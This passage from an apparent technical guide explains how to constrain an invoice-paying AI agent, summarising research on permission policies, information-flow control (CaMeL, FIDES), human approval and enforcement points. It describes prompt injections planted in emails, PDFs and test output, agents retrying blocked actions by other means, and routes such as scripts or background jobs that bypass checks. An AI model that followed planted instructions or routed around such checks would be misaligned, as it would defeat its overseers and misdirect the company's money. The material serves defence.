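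1. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "the recipient is alice".
2. Before a call runs, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and tries the forbidding ones first. The first rule whose conditions fit decides the matter. If none fits, Progent blocks the call.
3. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have written.
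4. After each tool call, a model judges whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy.
5. A solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old. Progent applies a narrower policy at once and holds a wider one for approval.

If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The solver therefore looks for a single call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If it finds one, the change is a widening, however strict the rest of P′ is. For the invoice agent, cutting the ceiling to £1,500 would be a narrowing, but adding one new account at the same time would make the change a widening, because the agent could then pay that account.

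In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model that drafts the policy proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This needs approval because it widens the agent's permissions. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, the model limits posts to alice, and Progent applies that change without approval. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if both the agent and the model follow the instruction, adding a tool for sending email would widen the permissions again, and the approver can refuse.

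Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. On the ASB benchmark, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents maintained their success rate on ordinary tasks in both benchmarks.

Those figures mostly measure how well a model (GPT-4o, from 2024) writes policies. The solver contributed little to them, because in these runs Progent automatically approved every update that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The model's first draft, with no updates, had already reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. Approval should matter more against an attacker who knows that Progent is in use. In an earlier version of the experiments, a planted line telling the model to permit the necessary tools raised attack success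 against the banking agent from 2.8% to 12.5%, although similar attacks on the current version made only a marginal difference. A person who refused such requests would stop these attacks, and only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

When Progent blocks a call, its default message tells the agent to continue with other tools or arguments. This lets legitimate tasks continue, but it also encourages the agent to look for another way to do what was blocked, which ended badly at PocketOS. A company that isn't sure its policy is complete should change the message to tell the agent to stop and report.

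### Resources

A rule about a tool's arguments applies only to that tool, so a company has to write it again for every other tool that reaches the same resource. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. An application arranges its resources in a tree, such as years that contain months that contain days, and each permission allows an action on one branch, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developers determines which permissions the call needs. AC4A refuses the call unless the agent's permissions cover all of them.

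In their demonstration, an agent with permission to read June in an Outlook calendar could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed the user's permission to book a particular one, and then a further permission to read the credit card. The same permissions applied when the agent used the websites, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw them. Sharma and Grossman didn't measure how many attacks this would stop.

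Pairing a resource with an action would have helped PocketOS, because a permission to change web domains wouldn't have covered deleting a disk. But AC4A isn't enough on its own for payments, because it can't yet express a condition such as "checkout below 200 dollars". It also leaves unmapped elements on web pages visible, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default used in the supplier table.

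There isn't always a single set of permissions that satisfies least privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had more than one smallest sufficient set, as did 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternative sets always authorised different operations, so someone has to decide which unneeded operations the company would rather risk allowing.

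### Duration

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures excess authority by counting, at each step of a task, the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, and then adding up the counts. The invoice agent handles an invoice in four steps, each of which needs a different permission. If it holds all four throughout, the excess is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the excess is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If each permission ends with its step, the excess is zero.

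They also ran a small test in which an agent had to send one email, and a planted message then told it to send another to an outsider. The second email went out in all nine runs where the permission to send outlasted its step, and in none of the three where the permission expired with the step. The design more or less guaranteed this result, because the program issuing the short permissions had the whole task in advance, while a real one would have to predict what the task required.

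A lease is a permission that expires. One way to set its length is to divide a fixed period by a risk weight. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses a period of 60 minutes, so an agent may keep a read permission (weight 1) for 60 minutes and a write permission (weight 3) for 20 minutes. The system that issued the lease ends it, whether or not the agent cooperates.

Time-limited permissions suit reading data better than making payments, because an agent can send a lot of money in 20 minutes. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose leases that can run out after a single use. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue (a report of work to do) in a named software project. A model drafts a lease for one issue in that project. A fixed program checks that the lease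 stays within the user's request, and creating the issue uses up the lease. If a hidden line in a PDF names a different project, the program won't allow an issue there, because the name didn't come from the user. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also applies this check on sources to the recipients of payments.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks through their system, IntentCap, which accepted nothing unsafe. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on whether it allowed what ordinary tasks required. They have not yet tested it against live attacks or an attacker who adapts to it. The invoice agent's right to make one payment for each matched order would be a lease of this kind.

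### Sub-agents

An agent that starts a sub-agent should never give it more authority than it has itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) turns this into a test that software can apply. The sub-agent's resources and permitted kinds of action must be subsets of the parent's, and its budget must be no larger. If the invoice agent had a limit of £10,000 a day and gave the same limit to each of two sub-agents, both would pass the test, but together they could spend £20,000. The payment service must therefore also count their spending against the parent's limit.

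Giving a sub-agent fewer permissions than its parent holds can make a large difference. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a permission system inside a coding agent's harness. Before the agent opens any project file, CapScope uses the user's request and the file names to set the maximum permissions for the whole task. A coordinating agent then gives each sub-agent some of those permissions. One sub-agent runs the tests, another edits the code and a third runs the tests again. If someone has planted an instruction in the test output to replace a signing key, the sub-agent that reads it can't carry it out, because it has no permission to edit anything.

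They tried this on five small repairs in Python, planting an instruction in one of five places each time, with 75 runs for each arrangement:

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

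The fixed list had almost no effect because the planted actions looked like ordinary work on the project. The shared policy did better, but it had to allow everything any agent needed, so the sub-agent reading the poisoned output could also edit the code. With CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs and usually tried again after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time. All three attacks that succeeded came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. Larger jobs would probably need permissions that are harder to predict.

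An agent with narrow permissions can still ask one with broader ones for help. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) describes a version of the confused deputy problem between agents. An agent that reads mail but can't make payments may persuade another agent to make one.

### Refusals and exceptions

Tight limits block legitimate work. Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the ceiling didn't allow the agent to edit the faulty file. In the earlier version of the Progent experiments, the Slack agent completed 61.9% of its tasks when its first policy stayed fixed, and 90.5% when the policy could change. The invoice agent would have similar trouble in a busy month. If it received sixty invoices for £200 each, the total would be £12,000, and the last ten suppliers would have to wait for payment.

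People don't put up with constant approval prompts for long. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of those users had turned on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Asking users to write the rules themselves doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents under user-written policies carried out 148 actions beyond what the task called for, and the users had approved 133 of them when prompted.

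*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) separates two rates that a company should know, the share of attacks that a control refuses and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose the invoice agent requests 1,200 payments in a month and the policy refuses 30. The finance manager checks those 30, finds that 27 were harmless and pays them by hand. The policy has wrongly refused only a little over 2% of harmless requests, but nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. Because fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate limit will produce mostly false alarms, and the manager will be tempted to stop checking them.

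The company should therefore count refusals by rule. If 24 of the 27 came from the daily limit in the last week of the month, it can raise the limit for that week and leave the supplier table unchanged. It should also recheck a sample of the refusals she overturned. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a high rate of overturned refusals could mean the limit is too tight or nobody is reading the requests any more.

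Limits that are too loose don't cause refusals, so the company has to find them in other ways. It can count the wrong payments that passed every check and were discovered later, when a supplier returned the money or the accounts didn't balance. It can also compare each limit with actual use. If no legitimate payment in three months has exceeded £900, a ceiling of £2,000 is at least £1,100 higher than those payments required.

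Exceptions can loosen a policy without anyone changing its text. Suppose the manager gets tired of month-end refusals and exempts the largest supplier from the daily limit. The agent can now send that supplier £40,000 an hour, in 20 payments of £2,000, and empty the account in twelve and a half hours. An exception for one invoice, at one amount, that expires on use would have solved her problem with a few more clicks. For each exception, the company should record who granted it, when it ends and how many payments have used it. If 400 of the month's 1,200 payments used an exception, the policy as written applied to only the other 800.

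## Separating what the agent proposes from what is carried out

The payment policy still has no record of the finance manager's approvals, and payments go out as soon as its checks pass, so she has no chance to step in. The company can fix both problems by splitting each payment into three jobs. The model proposes the payment, and a separate program decides whether it may go ahead. Another program, the only one that holds the bank credential, carries out exactly what the decision allows.

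### Proposal, decision and execution

An O'Reilly article on agents that move money or change critical records recommends replacing every tool that changes anything with a single tool that submits proposals. The model can still look things up. A proposal is a form with fixed fields, such as the invoice, the supplier and the amount. In the article's example, an underwriting agent with authority up to £10 million proposes cover for a property worth £15 million. The software rejects the proposal and passes the case to a senior underwriter, who no longer has to review every £2 million submission. The form may include the model's confidence in its proposal, but even a confidence of 0.99 doesn't raise the limit.

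The deciding program compares the form with the policy, the user's request and the company's records. *Faramesh* (2026) has the program check a normalised version of the action, written in one standard format. For payments, normalising would include removing spaces from account numbers, so that the same account can't pass in one format and fail in another.

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Progent) describes and tests a version of this pattern. The layer checks each proposal, then approves, revises or blocks it, or escalates it to a higher authority such as a human reviewer. It records the proposal, the checks and the final outcome. In one test, an agent negotiated sales with 50 simulated hostile buyers under rules that included a minimum price. With GPT-5.4-mini and no control layer, the agent broke a rule in 88% of the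 negotiations, and only 12% ended in a deal without a breach. With the layer, no breach took effect, and 96% ended in a deal without a breach.

Much of the gain in clean deals came from revising forbidden proposals. In a separate run with another model, Qwen-plus, blocking alone prevented every breach, but only 60% of negotiations ended in a deal. When the layer also replaced a forbidden price with the lowest permitted one and checked again, 94% did. A payment system shouldn't copy this exactly, since reducing a £2,400 payment to fit a £2,000 limit would leave the invoice part-paid. It should return the proposal to the model with the reason for rejecting it, and treat the model's response as a new proposal.

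The layer was much weaker on rules that fixed code couldn't apply. Shi, Liu and colleagues also had it learn privacy rules from past failures, and a language model judged whether each rule applied. These rules cut the share of hostile negotiations with a breach from 57.0% to 31.1%. Separating proposal from execution allows a check but doesn't guarantee that the check is good. The tests sent escalated cases to automatic revision, so they provide no evidence about human reviewers.

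Chahine's *Separating Intent from Execution* applies the same separation to systems with several agents. Xi's *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes this separation as defence in depth, where an attacker who gets past one layer of protection meets another.

### A change of bank details

Suppose the company lets the agent update the supplier table because payments are refused when suppliers change banks. A fraudster sends an email in the stationery firm's name with a new account number, and the model uses the update tool to enter it in the table. The next day, the firm's real invoice for £640 comes in. The payment passes the policy's checks because the account is in the table, the amount is under the ceiling and the day's total is within the limit. The checks worked as designed, but they relied on an account number supplied by the fraudster, who receives the money. He will keep receiving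 the firm's payments until it asks about the missing money, which could take a month.

When the jobs are separated, the model can propose a change to the table but can't make one. Its proposal lists the supplier, the old account, the new account and the email that supplied the new account number. The deciding program has a rule that an email alone is never enough to change a bank account, so it holds the proposal and suspends payments to the supplier. The finance manager then calls the supplier on the phone number already on file, not the one in the email. If the supplier doesn't recognize the new account, she rejects the change. If the supplier confirms it, she approves that account for that supplier, and a separate program writes it into the table.

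Payment proposals can also leave out the account number. The model names the supplier, and the payment program looks up the account in the table when it pays. An email then cannot redirect a payment, because the proposal has no field for an account.

Two weaknesses remain. The manager might approve the change without phoning, and the model might propose the wrong thing because it has read a hostile email. Researchers have studied the second problem more.

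### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the model that plans the work from reading the email at all. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and nothing else. For "pay today's invoices that match an order", it writes a short program that fetches each email, extracts the invoice number and amount, finds the order, and pays the supplier named on the order if the amounts agree.
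2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps whatever the tools return in variables that the planning model can't see.
3. Where the program needs text understood, the interpreter hands it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only fill in the fields requested. A hostile email might make this model return a false amount, but it can't add a step to the program.
4. Each value has a label recording where it came from, and anything computed from that value inherits the label.
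5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the policy. If the policy requires accounts to come from the supplier table, an account number copied from an email fails.

This design stops an outsider's text from choosing what the agent does, however persuasive the text is. But the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo didn't specify the format of each tool's results, so the researchers had to add them before CaMeL could do useful work. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. CaMeL also writes longer outputs than an agent that just picks its next tool, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that filter or reword the prompt.

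The bigger restriction is on the kind of task. "Do whatever is on Alice's list" has no plan until somebody reads the list.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planning model read untrusted text but restricts what the model can do afterwards. Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data.

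When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Bob, Cara} ∩ {Bob, Cara, Dev} = {Bob, Cara}

The conversation with the model has labels too, which become stricter as more data enters it. Before each tool call, FIDES applies whichever of two rules the tool requires. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. Developers can also apply the rules to individual arguments. For example, they could require a trusted recipient but let the body of the message include text from the web. For the invoice agent,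 they could require a trusted bank account but allow an untrusted payment reference.

An agent that read one email into its conversation would therefore be unable to pay anyone. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, and lets the planning model query a quarantined model about the text. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, and a policy may treat such an answer as safe to act on because it cannot contain an instruction. The planning model can also open the variable to read the full text, but it then loses permission to take consequential actions.

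Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off, and never against FIDES with the checks on. Adding labels and checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, even without hiding text in variables. FIDES hides the text so that the agent can finish more of its work under the checks.

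### The cost in completed tasks

With no attack under way, the share of tasks completed in the same tests was:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, a comparison of the last two rows. Its completion rate was 16 to 46 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks. For an invoice agent, the loss that matters is in banking, where many tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill to pay, and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks these tasks by design. A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

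Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from this kind of defence at up to 30% on AgentDojo, citing both FIDES and CaMeL. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a secure agent that gets no human help against an unprotected one that nobody would allow to make payments unsupervised. In practice, a person would have to approve every consequential call by the unprotected agent, so Kolluri and colleagues count the approvals needed.

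With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 human approvals over the tasks it completed, while the checks in FIDES reduced that to about 19 for a similar completion rate. When nobody was available to give approval, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%.

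Prudentia also lets a person vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each call that results from it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsing supplier email would be riskier, because a manager who endorsed the stationery firm's message would also be vouching for the new account number in it.

All these counts assume that the person approves every harmless call and stops every attack. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test any people, and the results of studies that did are much less reassuring.

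### Bad judgement and permitted calls

How much would be left to go wrong if the checks and the approver both worked? Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out four conditions that must all hold if an attacker is not to turn an agent away from what its user wanted. Here they are with a breach of each by the invoice agent, and their verdict on CaMeL:

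| Integrity | What it requires | A breach | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Every action goes back to an authenticated user's instruction | The agent pays because an email told it to | Enforced |
| Data flow | Data goes only where it is allowed to go | A supplier's receipt includes a line from payroll | Enforced |
| Judgement | Irrelevant text doesn't change a decision | A confident covering letter gets a false invoice accepted | Open |
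| Tool | Each tool does only what it declares | An invoice-reading plug-in copies the mailbox to a stranger | Open |

None of the eleven defences they reviewed covers all four. Progent's policies partly protect instructions and can firmly restrict the arguments of a call, but they don't protect judgement or tools. Sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files and network addresses, limit the harm from a malicious plug-in, but the plug-in can still misuse whatever the sandbox lets it reach. The threat from plug-ins is real. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

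Judgement is the hardest of the four, because the agent has to read the untrusted text in order to decide. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, the condition is that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for any added text δ that doesn't change the correct answer. Self-praise added to a scientific paper should leave a reviewing agent's score where it was. Nobody has a method that guarantees this, and detectors that look for planted instructions may find nothing, since praise isn't an instruction.

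The definition may be impossible to meet for invoices. Suppose a supplier bills £900 for goods that never arrived and attaches an invented delivery note. The note doesn't change what the company owes, so it shouldn't change the agent's decision. But an agent that has only the email can't tell an invented note from a real one. It would propose paying £900 to an approved supplier, which is within every limit, and the paying program would correctly carry it out. Better reasoning by the model wouldn't fix this, because the deciding program needs evidence that doesn't come from the supplier, such as the purchase order and the warehouse's record of deliveries.

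The same problem affects FIDES's yes-or-no answers. One bit is too small to carry an instruction, but if the question is "is this invoice genuine?", a false "yes" is all a fraudster needs. A company using such answers should keep them to questions where a wrong answer would do little harm, such as whether an email contains an invoice.

Hiding data from the agent can also distort its judgement. In one of the banking tasks, the agent was to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so GPT-4o looked at the amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious and changed the password. The password change broke no rule, because everything GPT-4o had looked at was trusted.

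### What an approval should cover

For the payments that do go to the finance manager, her decision needs a form as exact as the proposal's:

```
Action:       pay invoice 4471, supplier 118, £1,450.00
Relies on:    invoice 4471 unpaid; supplier record unchanged since 3 March
Approved by:  finance manager, 10:05
Valid until:  14:05, for one payment
```

The paying program compares this record with the requested payment and refuses if any detail differs. The check has to be this literal because people and models both interpret permission broadly, and an approval for £1,450 to supplier 118 leaves much less to interpret than a general request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a language model, called the classifier, replaces the human approver. In most of the dangerous actions it missed, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something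 the user said as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The line about what the approval relies on is needed because the facts can change between her decision and the payment. If a colleague pays invoice 4471 by hand at 10:30, her approval is still genuine at 11:00, but the payment would be a duplicate. The O'Reilly article describes a system that shows the approver the same snapshot of the facts that the agent used, then checks the facts again before anything runs. If they have changed too much, the software rejects the action despite the approval.

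An expiry time on each approval helps protect against changes that nobody thought to include in the record. If the supplier goes out of business at noon, every field in the record may still match, but if the payment is delayed until the next morning, the approval will have expired and a new decision will be needed. The program that makes the payment should keep its own list of used approvals, because rolling back the agent could otherwise make a used approval look unused.

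### How readily people approve

Anthropic's post on auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most of the commands were presumably safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work, so they seem willing to say no when they have something meaningful to read.

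The later post also describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real developers might do better, because the testers had no project to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces prompts. Even so, a finance manager who refused bad payments at the testers' rate would approve about 86 of every 100, so she would have to be several times more careful than they were for her approval to be a useful safeguard.

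Academic results are similar, though less stark. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which people who had no policy of their own, and whose agents asked them for approval at run time, approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

Part of the trouble is that prompts can show a command without its effect, as they did in 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the action can be undone. For the change of bank details, the manager's screen should show the old and new accounts side by side, name the email as the only source, and warn that the bank may not be able to recover payments to a wrong account.

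The other remedy is to ask less often. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, running Claude Code in a sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because actions inside the boundary no longer needed one. Auto mode also leaves most decisions to the classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, missing 17% of them. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and a company should treat payments with the same caution. A classifier could still screen proposals before they reach the manager, as long as it can only hold them or pass them on to her.

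If two or three payments a day exceed £1,000, the manager can reasonably read each one, which she couldn't do for all 40. To check whether she does, the company can copy the vendor's method and slip a false proposal into her queue every few weeks, with the paying program set to refuse it even if she approves it.

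## Placing the checks where the agent cannot go round them

The paying program can only refuse a payment that reaches it. If the agent can also run commands on the company's machine, it could write a script that sends an instruction straight to the payment service, bypassing both the policy and the finance manager. So the company has to decide where to place each check and confirm that the agent has no other route to the money.

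### Four places for a check

An enforcement point is a place in a system where software allows, holds or refuses an action. Most agents have four possible enforcement points: the harness, a proxy (a separate program that passes tool calls on to the tools), the operating-system sandbox around the agent's process, and the service that owns the resource. For the invoice agent, that last one is the payment service.

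| Enforcement point | Information available there | What it misses | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the conversation, the tool and its arguments | Whatever a program does once it is running | A script that calls the payment service directly |
| Proxy | The tool and arguments of each call that passes through | The task, unless the harness sends it along | A connection that doesn't use the proxy |
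| Sandbox | Files opened, programs started, connections made | What a connection is for | A permitted connection, used for a forbidden payment |
| Payment service | Every payment from the account, and the credential behind it | The invoice and the reason for paying | A different account |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places to put a check and finds one trade-off among them. The closer a check is to the resource, the harder it is to avoid, but the less information it has about the task. A sandbox, for instance, may stop a command that erases a disk, but it can't determine whether the user's task called for sending an email. A check in the harness could catch the agent about to pay £910 on an invoice for £91, which the payment service has no way to detect. But if a script requested £500,000, the request would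 bypass the harness's tool check, and the payment service could still refuse it.

### How much each place covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which ones a check in each position would catch. A proxy for tools reached over the web catches one, or three if the company sends all its tool servers' traffic through it. A check in the harness catches five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system through which every program opens files and connections, could catch 13.

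Five routes escape every check outside the kernel:

- a tool inside the harness's own process that opens a file or connection directly
- a message to a helper program on the same machine
- a job left with a scheduler to run later
- a background program that keeps going after its tool call has ended
- a request that a tool server sends back into the harness

Adding a proxy to a harness check helps with none of them, though it gives the company more information about the calls the check already catches.

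Toyoda and colleagues then tested real controls on 15 actions, using a sensor in the kernel to record what happened. Together, a harness check and a proxy covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, went ahead unchecked. The results matched the predictions, but the actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the figures for the other 11 come from analysis.

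Kernel-level control did much less well in practice than it could in principle. ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions. It missed every tool call and one network message of a kind it doesn't cover. Kernel records also lack context, since they give a file path or a network address but not the tool call or session behind it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a way to supply some of that context. The harness notifies AgentBouncer when a tool starts, and sends it the tool's description and the model's last response. AgentBouncer then intercepts each system call and network request while the tool runs, and uses this information to allow or deny it. This could catch a program that connects to the payment service while the agent is supposed to be reading an email. However, a language model makes some of the decisions, so nobody can test them completely.

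None of these arrangements includes a check in the service that owns the resource. For money, the most important place for a check is the payment service, because every payment from the account has to go through it, whichever of the 15 routes the instruction took.

### AEGIS

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a check that intercepts calls in the harness and judges them on a separate server:

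1. **Interception.** Two added lines of code alter the libraries through which the harness calls the model. When a response contains a tool call, the altered library sends the tool's name and arguments to the AEGIS server and suspends the agent until an answer comes back.
2. **Extraction.** The server pulls every piece of text out of the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 pieces. If it has to cut anything off, it treats the call as suspicious, so burying a command deeper doesn't help an attacker.
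3. **Classification.** It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, requests for password files and leaks of personal data. The content outranks the tool's name, so a destructive command can't pass as harmless because the tool has a harmless name.
4. **Policy.** It tests the call against the company's own rules, which are in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what a piece of data may contain.
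5. **Outcome.** If the call breaks a rule, AEGIS blocks it. If the classification rates the risk as high or critical, AEGIS holds the call for a person. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

A command to delete part of a running server, for example, goes to a reviewer, who sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for concern, and clicks to allow or block it. The harness checks for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes while the agent waits. A reviewer may be away for longer than that, so the company should make sure that an unanswered request is refused.

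AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues built from known techniques. It also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries that contained an "or". Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, with 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. Nobody would notice this delay, because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since AEGIS's pattern list should do well on the techniques it was written for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through.

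The patterns would not stop a £500,000 payment to an approved supplier, because nothing in it resembles an attack. The company would have to add its own rule capping each payment at £2,000, which is easy to write in JSON Schema. But a schema describes one call at a time, so the £10,000 limit over 24 hours would need other software. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS offers no protection against calls that bypass the altered libraries, and the script's calls to the payment service bypass them.

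### AgentSpec and Agentao

AgentSpec is a small language for rules, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce with a request to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and gets money regularly, but the user may know other Bobs. A rule therefore asks the user to confirm any transfer to somebody outside the family. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One for the invoice agent might be:

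```
rule @large_payment
trigger Pay
check amount_over_1000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A developer writes the test behind "amount_over_1000". If the test is met, the software can stop the action, ask the user, run another action, or have the model examine its own plan. The last option is only advisory because the software guarantees that the model examines the plan but leaves the decision to the model.

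In tests with rules written by people, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by simulated robots and all traffic violations by simulated cars, with delays in milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robots, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A company should have a person write its payment policy, which is short enough to write by hand.

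AgentSpec steps in only when a rule's trigger and condition are met. If the agent gains a new tool for scheduling payments and nobody writes a rule for it, AgentSpec won't stop the agent from using it.

Agentao treats the application that contains the agent, which it calls the host, as the source of all authority. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, give the order in which it decides on a proposed call:

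1. Deny it if it is on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it breaks a restriction set for this run.
4. Otherwise apply the first of the host's rules that matches, and failing that the first rule of the current mode. A rule can allow the call, deny it or prompt a person.
5. If nothing matches, prompt a person if the tool's developer marked it as needing confirmation, and otherwise allow it.

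The finance manager's nine o'clock request to hold one supplier's invoices could go in at step 3, because restrictions on a run come before general permissions. No broader rule would override it, and summarizing the conversation could not remove it. Step 5 is a weak point because a payment tool that no rule covers and nobody marked would run. The company should add a last rule that denies everything else.

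Jin and colleagues published no measurements, so we don't know how Agentao compares with the other two in how well it stops attacks or how much delay it adds. After a refusal, Agentao instructs the model not to try the same thing by other means. This might have helped PocketOS's agent, though the model can still ignore the instruction.

### Checking that nothing gets past

All three systems work in the harness or close to it, so all three leave the script uncovered. To find such gaps, the company can go through the following steps:

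1. List every credential that the agent's process can reach, starting from the inventory and adding any in environment variables, saved logins or the harness's own settings.
2. List every route out of the process. This includes network addresses, helper programs, schedulers, other agents and any command line. The 15 routes in guardscope make a good checklist.
3. For each credential and each route that could carry it to the account, name the check that the request would meet.
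4. On a test account, send a payment that the check must refuse, by that route and with that credential. Confirm that the refusal arrives, that it gives the right reason and that the log has a record of it.
5. Where there is no check, delete the credential or close the route. If the agent really needs both, add a check.
6. Repeat this whenever somebody adds a tool or a credential, or updates the harness.

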